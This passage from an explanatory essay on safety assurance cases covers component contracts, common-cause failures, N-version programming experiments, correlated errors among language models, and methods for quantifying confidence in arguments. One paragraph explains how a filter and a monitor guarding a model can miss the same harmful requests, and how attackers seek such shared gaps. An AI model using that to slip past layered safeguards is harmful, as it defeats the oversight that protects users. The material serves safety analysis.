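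The people who write a subclaim and the people who use it must understand it the same way, and Rushby doubts that GSN's notation for modules is precise enough for that. Rushby would like authors to state a subclaim's assumptions where they define it and check them wherever it is used. In 2015 the tools did not enforce this.

### Keeping components apart

Kelly gives an example of an argument that a system is safe because functions A, B and C are each safe. This step relies on the claim that the functions are independent, which has its own module. Independence was fairly easy to support on older aircraft, because each function had its own computers. In integrated modular avionics, functions share computers, so one faulty program might overwrite another's memory, take all the processor's time, or flood the network with messages.

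Engineers prevent this with partitioning, which protects programs from each other as if each had its own computer. A separation kernel, which is a small, specialised operating system, keeps programs out of each other's memory and limits their use of the processor. On the network, extra devices control when each component can transmit. These protections have to come from outside the components, because nobody can rely on a faulty program to stay out of other programs' memory. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, therefore want designers to think about the safety case while choosing the architecture. It is hard to make a modular safety argument for an architecture without such protections, and hard to add them later.

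Rushby distinguishes interactions along unintended paths from unexpected behaviour along intended ones. Partitioning eliminates only the unintended paths. Suppose a secret system has to pass some information to an unclassified one through a program that removes anything sensitive. Partitioning can ensure that nothing bypasses the program, but someone still has to show that the program removes what it should. Partitioning wouldn't have prevented the leak from the two machines with screens, because the engineer connected them on purpose.

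### Components that have failed

Ordinary contracts describe how components behave when they work. An aircraft certifier also wants to know what happens when they fail, so Rushby argues that contracts must cover failures too. For example, the controller for a thrust reverser, which helps to slow an aircraft after landing, may use sensor readings from the engine controller. Its normal contract can assume that these readings are accurate and recent. It also needs an abnormal contract, which states what it will do if the readings stop or become corrupt. The abnormal contract may still have to assume that the engine is not out of control, but the engine controller's certifiers would require that anyway.

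Rushby argues that a failed component can still meet some guarantees because its own parts can fail separately. For example, if the engine controller's software fails, a mechanical backup might still shut down the engine safely. This requires partitioning inside the component too, so that the failed software can't disable the backup.

Failures can also spread back and forth between components. If the engine controller gets worse, the thrust reverser may get worse too, which may make the engine controller worse still. To prevent this, Rushby numbers the guarantees, with 0 for normal service and higher numbers for poorer service, and grades the faults inside a component on the same scale. If a component has internal faults of grade i, and every component it deals with provides service at level i or better, it must provide service at level i or better. A grade 1 fault in the engine controller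 may bring the thrust reverser down to level 1, but the reverser's poorer service cannot bring the engine controller down to level 2.

Checking how component failures affect a whole system requires a lot of analysis, even when the system is small. Elmqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani (2006), in *Safety-Oriented Design of Component Assemblies using Safety Interfaces*, studied a car's adaptive cruise controller, which has four components. They identified 18 ways for these to fail, which make 153 possible pairs of failures. They analysed each failure on its own and a selection of the pairs.

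### Where contracts stop

Concorde's tyres illustrate the main limit of contracts. In normal use, the tyres carry the aeroplane's weight on the runway and give off heat after the wheels fold away. Engineers could write contracts for both interactions. But a burst tyre can send pieces through the fuel tanks in the wings. This interaction bypasses all the normal interfaces, and the same tyre on a different aeroplane might not pose the danger. Rushby concludes that certifying the parts of an aeroplane separately is infeasible in general, and proposes contracts only for programs that share computers, where partitioning can block unintended paths.

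Programs can affect each other through the machinery they control, even when they exchange no data. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* lists this among the interfaces that engineers overlook. Similarly, a heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 20 in the same room may run against each other all day, although each works correctly. A separation kernel would not prevent this, because they interact through the air in the room.

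Software can find some missing assumptions. In Rushby's example, two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker compares their answers. If the answers differ, the pair shuts down. The obvious assumption is that the processors never both fail and give the same wrong answer. Rushby used a model checker to look for other ways the pair could produce a wrong answer, added an assumption to exclude each one it found, and ran it again. After four assumptions, the model checker found no more.

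One of the four is easy to miss. Both processors are working, but the wire that supplies them gives each a different wrong input, and the two inputs happen to lead to the same answer. If the processors are squaring a number that should be 5, they might receive 3 and −3. Both would answer 9 instead of 25, and the checker would detect no disagreement. Designers can prevent this by having the checker compare the inputs too. But if the wire gives both processors the same wrong input, no comparison between them will reveal it, so somebody has to judge how likely that is. The model checker could find these problems only because Rushby's model allowed the wire to go wrong. The model treated the checker as perfect, so the search could not reveal any problem with it.

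*Model-Based Compositional Reasoning for Complex Systems of Systems (SoS)* (Aiello, Rodes and colleagues, 2016) gives two conditions for reasoning from components to a whole. The components must deliver their guarantees under the stated assumptions, and those assumptions must be comprehensive. Engineers can test or prove the guarantees. Showing that the assumptions are comprehensive is much like showing that a list of hazards is complete, and just as hard. Contracts therefore replace much of the problem of emergence with the problem of incomplete lists. This is still progress, because a reviewer can look for a missing assumption more easily than for a flaw in "the system is safe if its parts are".

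Some assumptions are very hard to write down. A level crossing's contract has to assume something about drivers. "Drivers stop at red lights" is false, and an accurate assumption would have to describe what tired, impatient and distracted drivers do. (Components trained on data raise a similar difficulty, because they have no written design from which to derive guarantees.) Sometimes the designers can change the system so that it needs a weaker assumption. With barriers across the whole road, safety depends less on drivers obeying the lights, though the designers then have to consider a car trapped between the barriers.

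## Shared causes that make subclaims fail together

Suppose the level crossing has two train detectors, and each misses one train in 1,000. An author wants to claim that both miss the same train only once in a million times, and supports this with a subclaim about each detector, backed by years of good records. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 gives the right answer if the detectors fail independently. But if they share a power cable and a digger cuts it, both stop. The crossing may therefore miss trains far more often than once in a million, even if each detector's record is accurate. The step needs a side-claim that the detectors fail independently, which testing one detector at a time cannot support.

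### The beta factor

Engineers often allow for common causes with a number called the beta factor, or β. It is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. (A channel is one of several parts that can each do the same job, like the two detectors.) If each channel fails on a fraction p of demands, both fail together on a fraction of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The channels therefore fail together on about 5 demands in 100,000, about fifty times more often than if they were independent. The second detector makes a missed train about 20 times rarer, although the author expected 1,000 times. A third detector would hardly help if the common causes disabled it too, because the first term would stay the same.

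The result depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to estimate. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory about shared faults in a weapons stockpile describe the method as widely used, but describe setting β without enough data as "tricky". An engineer who picks 1% instead of 5% makes the pair of detectors look nearly five times as reliable.

### Physical causes, design causes and shared evidence

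Some common causes are physical, such as a shared power supply, a hot compartment or a flood. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system. Distance and separate supplies protect against many of these causes. A second cable along a different route would have kept one detector working.

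Placing two detectors far apart doesn't protect against faults in a design they share. Two detectors with identical software have the same software faults, so a train that confuses one will probably confuse the other. Even if different teams write the software, they may use the same code library or work from the same specification. If the specification gives the wrong top speed for trains, both teams may write software that reacts too late. Components trained on the same data can also share faults that come from that data.

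Two subclaims can also share evidence. Suppose engineers test both detectors against one test oracle, and the oracle is wrong about slow freight trains. Both detectors can then pass every test yet miss those trains. Once someone discovers the oracle's mistake, both subclaims lose their support, even though the oracle did not cause the detectors to fail. In back-to-back testing, engineers run two programs on the same inputs and accept an answer whenever the programs agree. This makes it easy to run many tests, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both programs make in the same way.

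Different test methods can also miss the same faults. Two methods that each find 90% of faults will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* analyses this problem using mathematics first developed for programs written by separate teams.

### Why separately written programs fail together

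In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same task without communicating, and the system runs all the programs and usually takes the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the programs would not fail independently even if the teams worked in complete isolation, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

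In their model, θ(x) is the probability that a program fails on demand x, if we pick the program at random from all those that teams might write. For any particular demand, two such programs do fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over demands and Var is the variance. The squared average is the answer that independence would give. A variance is never negative, so programs can match independence only if every demand is equally hard.

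Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and two programs each fail with probability 0.1 on hard demands and never on the rest. Each program's average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. The actual probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times as high. If one program fails, the demand must be hard, so the other's chance of failing rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

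Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware, with operating conditions in place of demands. Two pumps that are both more likely to fail in hot weather will tend to fail on the same days, even if neither affects the other.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to "forced diversity", where a manager makes the teams work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages or test methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) is their account of it. Each method of working, A or B, now has its own difficulty function, and

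P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose each method finds 1% of demands hard, but not necessarily the same 1%:

| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
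| All | 100 |
| Half | 50 |
| 1%, the overlap expected by chance | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Diverse programs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real project, because estimating the covariance takes many programs written by each method. They conclude that nobody can infer that a pair of programs fails once in a million demands from the fact that each fails once in 1,000, so someone has to measure the pair's failure rate directly. For 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, that takes about 4.6 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme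 reliabilities that some life-critical systems need.

Keeping teams apart can also do harm. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 on the grounds that it would restrict conversation between software engineers and system engineers. Those conversations are an important protection against mistakes in the requirements, which may make every version wrong.

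### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

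Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independence would predict about 126, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Around half of the faults involved more than one program, and some of these were subtle. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Students at the two universities also made some of the same mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain the result.

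Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million. Some groups of three did worse than some single programs, so a project manager cannot use these averages to predict how reliable one particular group will be.

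The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to develop it, and three of his former students. They objected to the "casual programming process", the student programmers and the small number of acceptance tests, and said that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. They also found no sign that the UCLA experiment most often cited against them had tested for independence. Its researchers had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A team that included one of the critics later ran a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis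 that failures were independent. The critics had no measurements showing that a stricter process would make the remaining failures independent, though it might well leave fewer faults.

Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. One critic objected that the system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers agree. Whether this difference matters depends on the parent claim. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. For the claim that trains do not collide, such a disagreement is fairly harmless, but it would not be harmless for a system that must keep working, such as the flight controls of an aeroplane.

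Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is much bigger than necessary when the points are almost in a line.

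Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs, so voting did little for a trio in which two programs shared a mistake.

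### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

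A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting could not identify which model to trust.

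Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the estimate is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families with an average correlation of 0.39, which made it equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People often disagree about such questions, so some of the 51 may have had more than one defensible answer.

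A similar pattern appears in programs, which have a clearer standard of correctness. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

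Using models from different families seems the natural remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it made little difference. They gave pairs of models true and false statements and measured how often both accepted a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false statements and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that happens with probability

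p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

which has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's result. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family. Yet both models accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8%. With another method, mixing families made the result slightly worse. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and a partner from another family might simply be less accurate.

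Correlation matters more when errors are rare, as they need to be in a safeguard. Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of a model and a monitor behind it, and each misses 1% of harmful requests. If their misses were independent, 0.01% of harmful requests would get past both. With a correlation of 0.26, about 0.27% would, or 27 times as many. The correlation for harmful requests could be quite different from the one for true and false statements, so the developer would have to measure it. Attackers make matters worse because they look for requests that both layers miss.

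Measuring shared errors normally requires someone who knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this, using pairs of opposite statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which statement is true. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. The count misses every case where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a low count is not evidence that the models are independent.

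### Common-cause analysis in aviation

Aircraft engineers have a routine for challenging claims of independence. In a fault tree, an AND gate marks an event that happens only if all the failures below it happen, and analysts usually multiply the probabilities of those failures. The side-claim is that the failures are independent. Common-cause analysis, part of the aviation guideline ARP4761, looks for reasons why this might be false. It has three parts:

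- Zonal safety analysis examines the aircraft one region at a time, looking at how equipment is installed, whether neighbouring systems could interfere with each other, and what maintenance errors are possible.
- Particular risks analysis starts with an event outside the systems, and works out everything that the event could damage. AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction* gives fire, leaking fluids, bird strikes and lightning as examples.
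- Common mode analysis looks for things that supposedly independent components have in common, such as software, a manufacturer or a maintenance procedure.

The zonal part of common cause analysis covers systems that are connected only by being close together, like the Nimrod's hot-air duct and its refuelling equipment. Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014) point out in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* that most safety analysis starts from schematics, which do not adequately show how the hardware fits into the aircraft.

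A thorough search for common causes is good evidence for independence, but it can miss some, just as a list of hazards can be incomplete. The arrangement that switches between channels is a common cause that is easy to overlook. Rushby's *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence* describes an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, with some of its fuel tanks critically low. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send its data to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the system gave control to the one that could not send anything. Further backups did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed.

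Rushby's solution is to put a figure on the remaining doubt. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels. Channel A is complex and fails on one demand in 1,000. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults at all, and the probability that it has any is one in 1,000. Multiplying is reasonable here, because whether B contains a fault has nothing to do with whether A fails on a particular demand. Rushby then adds C, the probability of a common cause such as a misunderstood requirement, and cautiously assumes that it would defeat both channels. The probability that the system fails on a demand is about

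C + P_A × P_B

If C is one in 100,000, the total is 0.00001 + 0.000001, or 1.1 in 100,000. Making channel A ten times more reliable would only reduce this to 1.01 in 100,000, so the developers would do better to spend their time checking the requirements.

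## How confidence in subclaims combines

Suppose an author is 90% sure of one subclaim, 85% sure of another and 80% sure of a third. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares seven formulas for calculating confidence in the parent claim, which give results from 55% to 99.7% for these figures. The right formula depends on how the subclaims are related.

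Confidence here means the subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus that probability. The claim can itself include a probability. For example, someone might be 95% sure that "the system fails on at most one demand in a million." *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this confidence to a prediction of sunshine from a weather forecaster whose sunshine predictions have been right 19 times out of 20.

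### When the parent claim needs every subclaim

If we assume for now that the side-claim is true, the subclaims of a sound step together imply the parent claim, so the probability of the parent claim is at least the probability that all the subclaims are true.

The most cautious formula adds the doubts. The probability that at least one subclaim is false is at most the sum of the individual doubts, 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.45, so all three subclaims are true with a probability of at least 0.55, however they are related. (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* states that this sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when no two subclaims can be false together.) The probability that all three are true is at most 0.80, because it cannot exceed the probability that the weakest one is true.

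If the subclaims are independent, their probabilities multiply, and 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 is 0.612. If they are not, the chain rule still gives the right answer:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that confidence in the second subclaim rises to 0.89 if the first is true, and that confidence in the third rises to 0.95 if the first two are true. With confidence of 0.9 in the first subclaim, confidence that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, or about 0.761.

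An example about cyberattacks shows how much the choice matters. The parent claim is that an AI developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. There are three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of the attack being detected.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim of the safety case becoming false.

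The side-claim is that these steps follow one another without delay. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the source of the example, uses illustrative figures that give confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three subclaims. The doubts add up to 115%, so summing them shows only that confidence in the whole claim is at least zero. The product of the three confidences is about 22%.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this product is a chain. The subclaim about revising the safety case already assumes detection, so 81% is the confidence in revision given detection, and the calculation doesn't need to assume independence. They call the result exact, which is true for the claim that the developer meets all three deadlines. But the parent claim requires only a total of seven days, and a developer that took two days to detect an attack could make up the time by revising the safety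 case in three. So 22% is a lower limit on confidence in the parent claim. Averaging the three figures would give 62%, which is higher than the confidence that anyone would notice the attack in time.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidence in the subclaims, or adding up the doubts, at every step. They no longer do, because the resulting confidence shrinks towards the top of an argument and depends very little on the argument's structure. If a case needs 100 independent subclaims and each is 99% certain, the product is only 37%. Even the cyberattack example, which has seven components counting its side-claims, would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

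These figures are only lower limits on the probability of the parent claim, which can be true even if a subclaim is false. A regulator who mistook 37% for the probability that the system is safe would reject nearly everything.

### When subclaims support the same claim

Sometimes an author adds a subclaim as reinforcement. Suppose a team wants to show that its software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might set off. The team is 95% confident from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it.

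Bloomfield and Rushby still want both subclaims to be true before anyone accepts the parent claim. To calculate confidence, though, they treat each subclaim as removing some of the ways the parent claim could be false. Testing removes 95% of these concerns. If static analysis is as effective on the remaining 5% as it is overall, it removes 90% of that. Multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so confidence rises to 99.5%. For the three original figures, this "product of doubts" is 0.003, which gives 99.7%.

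But static analysis may work less well on what testing leaves, since two methods often miss the same faults. If static analysis removes only concerns that testing has already removed, it adds nothing, and confidence stays at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment, and the combined confidence is then the highest of the individual figures. They see little use for it except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify assuming independence. The difference is largest when confidence is low. For two subclaims at 49% each, the product of doubts gives 74%, but the true figure could range from 49%, if both remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

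### Doubt about the side-claim

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubt about the side-claim by multiplying the combined confidence by confidence in the side-claim. In the software example, the side-claim is that testing and static analysis are diverse enough. If the team is 90% sure of that, its combined confidence falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% the team had from testing alone, so on this calculation adding static analysis has made the team less confident.

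This odd result comes from leaving something out. If C is the parent claim and W is the side-claim, then

P(C) = P(C given W) × P(W) + P(C given not W) × P(not W)

Multiplying keeps only the first term, which amounts to assuming that the parent claim is false whenever the side-claim is. That is too pessimistic here, because the team still has its tests even if the two methods miss the same faults. The second term is therefore about 0.95 × 0.10, and adding it to 0.8955 gives about 99%.

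The second term is much harder to estimate when the side-claim is that a list of hazards is complete. If the list omits a hazard, nobody has checked whether the system is still safe, so ignoring the second term is a sensible precaution.

### Averaging over hazards

For a split over hazards, components or operating conditions, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a weighted average. Their example has two hazards and three subclaims. They put 60% of the risk in Hazard 1 alone, 30% in Hazard 2 alone, and 10% in everything else, including both hazards together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the average is

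0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

They then multiply by 99% confidence in the side-claim, that the three parts are complete and do not overlap, and get 89.6%.

If we read the three figures as probabilities that the subclaims are true, the probability that every hazard is under control can't be 0.905. It is at most 0.80, the figure for the weakest subclaim, because the system can't cope with everything unless it copes with "everything else". The doubts are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.35, so the probability that all three subclaims are true is at least 0.65. If the subclaims are independent, it is 0.684.

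If the developers have controlled each part of the risk either completely or not at all, the average of 90.5% is the share of the total risk that we should expect them to have controlled. This holds whether or not the subclaims are independent. The developers can still have nearly a one-in-three chance of having left some hazard uncontrolled.

The weighted average also fits a claim about a single case when nobody yet knows which case it will be. Suppose a railway is about to install one level crossing, with a 60% chance that it will be single-track and a 40% chance that it will be double-track. The probability that this crossing is safe is the weighted average of the probabilities that each version is safe. The claim that both versions are safe requires the probability that both subclaims are true. This also applies to most hazard splits in assurance cases, because their parent claim is that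 all the hazards are under control.

The table applies all seven formulas to the original confidence figures of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. In the formulas, c is the confidence in a subclaim and d is the doubt.

| Calculation | Formula | Result | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | 0.55 | The parent claim needs every subclaim, and nobody knows how they are related |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 | The parent claim needs every subclaim, and they are independent |
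| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The parent claim needs every subclaim, and each figure takes the earlier subclaims as true |
| Average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) ÷ 3 | 0.85 | The question is how much of the risk is under control, and each part carries the same risk |
| Weighted average | 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.2c₃ | 0.865 | The same question, when the parts carry 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk |
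| Maximum | Highest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0.9 | The subclaims support the same claim, and the weaker ones add nothing |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (d₁ × d₂ × d₃) | 0.997 | The subclaims support the same claim and miss different things independently |

Doubt about the parent claim is 0.45 in the top row and 0.003 in the bottom row, 150 times smaller. An author who reports only the final percentage therefore omits the most important part of the calculation.

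### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve published techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Six drew on Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Five used Bayesian networks, and one used weighted averages. When Graydon and Holloway slightly altered the worked examples that the inventors had published, nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results.

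Good evidence about some hazards can hide bad evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway applied one of the techniques to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence on all of them, and got a score of 0.801. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, which made the proof about one hazard worthless. The score fell only to 0.765, and the argument would still have passed.

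The score can also depend on how the analysts count hazards. Graydon and Holloway relabelled nineteen of the hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The 0.079 looks like a slip, because it is the total for the three remaining hazards divided by 21. Dividing by three gives about 0.56, which is still a large drop.

A technique that multiplied confidence figures had the opposite problem. For a system with twenty hazards, the assessor was certain that four were under control, and had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The technique gave "very low" confidence that the system was safe, the same result as for a system with almost no evidence about one of its hazards.

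In one Bayesian network, Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The network's inventors had assumed that the premises would be adequate at least 80% of the time even when the list was incomplete, and had called these probabilities "very arbitrary".

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not apply to their method because they calculate confidence only for arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. Reviewers would reject a worthless proof or a hopeless hazard list before that calculation. Even without this review, multiplying by confidence in the side-claim would give about 89.9% confidence in the hazard-list example with a good list and 0.09% with a bad one.

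This deals with the extreme cases, but a milder form of the first problem remains. Suppose a team is 99% sure of nineteen subclaims and 80% sure of one, and reviewers accept all twenty as true. With equal weights, the average is about 98%, although confidence that all twenty are true cannot exceed 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to weak subclaims like this one. A reader who checks each subclaim's figure may notice it, but someone who sees only the average at the top will not.

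Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss the relabelling problem as contrived because hazards usually divide naturally. A better answer is that their formula weights each hazard by its share of the risk, so a hazard that combines nineteen others should keep their combined weight, and the score would stay at 0.765. The problem arises in Graydon and Holloway's example because they gave every hazard the same weight, as the technique's inventors had done.

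Graydon and Holloway also complain that hardly anyone has tested these techniques. They found only two empirical studies, an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system give similar results, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains derivations and worked examples but no tests of this kind.

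Without such tests, people may trust a precise number more than they should. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. But verbal estimates can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant.

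### Bayesian networks

None of the simple formulas works well when subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is an argument that some software is correct. They are 99% confident in the specification, 97% confident that the software passed its tests and 92% confident in the test oracle. Averaging these gives 96%, but the probability that all three are true is at most 92%. The average also ignores the specification's effect on everything else. If the specification is wrong, the software and the oracle will probably both be wrong, and the tests may not reveal the error.

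A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain statement and arrows showing which statements directly affect which others. For each node, the team estimates a probability for every combination of the nodes that affect it. A program then uses Bayes' theorem to work out how learning one thing should change confidence in the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby use these estimates:

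- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
- The software is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is not.
- The oracle is correct with probability 95% if the specification is correct, and 2% if it is not.
- Correct software always passes its tests if the oracle is correct, and passes half the time if it is not.
- Incorrect software passes with probability 5% if the oracle is correct, and 30% if it is not.

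These figures imply a probability of about 0.54% that the software and the oracle are both wrong. If their errors were independent, the probability would be about 0.09%, a sixth as high. Correct software passes its tests about 97% of the time, and incorrect software about 14% of the time. (Bloomfield and Rushby print 33% for incorrect software, but their own table allows at most 30%.) The team is about 98.5% confident in the software before testing and 99.8% confident if it passes. If it fails, it is still about 68% likely to be correct, because a bad oracle is the more probable explanation.

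The network also shows where more work would help. Bloomfield and Rushby add a node for how easy the specification is to test, which affects the oracle's reliability. If the team goes ahead only when the specification is easy to test, the chance that incorrect software passes falls from about 14% to about 8%.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked" these probabilities "from the air". They think the main benefit of building the network is having to consider how the subclaims depend on each other and seeing what happens when the estimates change. No program can produce such a network from an assurance case, because the case does not record the dependencies. They therefore recommend networks only for the steps that need them.

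*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A single probability can't distinguish someone who has strong evidence on both sides from someone who has no evidence at all, since both might say 50%. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, therefore use Subjective Logic, a relative of Dempster–Shafer theory. Each claim gets three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, they are usually

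belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. After 98 successes and no failures, uncertainty falls to 0.02.

Herd and colleagues want one set of rules for combining confidence throughout an argument drawn in GSN, so that anyone can work up from the evidence to the top claim. The rule for each split depends on its purpose. If the split divides a complex claim into parts, they treat the parent claim as needing every part and use a form of multiplication. If any one of the subclaims would be enough, they use a form of "or". If several pieces of evidence support the same claim, they merge them in a way that reduces uncertainty. They would therefore use multiplication for a split over hazards, where Bloomfield and Rushby would take an average. Multiplication seems right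 if the parent claim is that every hazard is under control.

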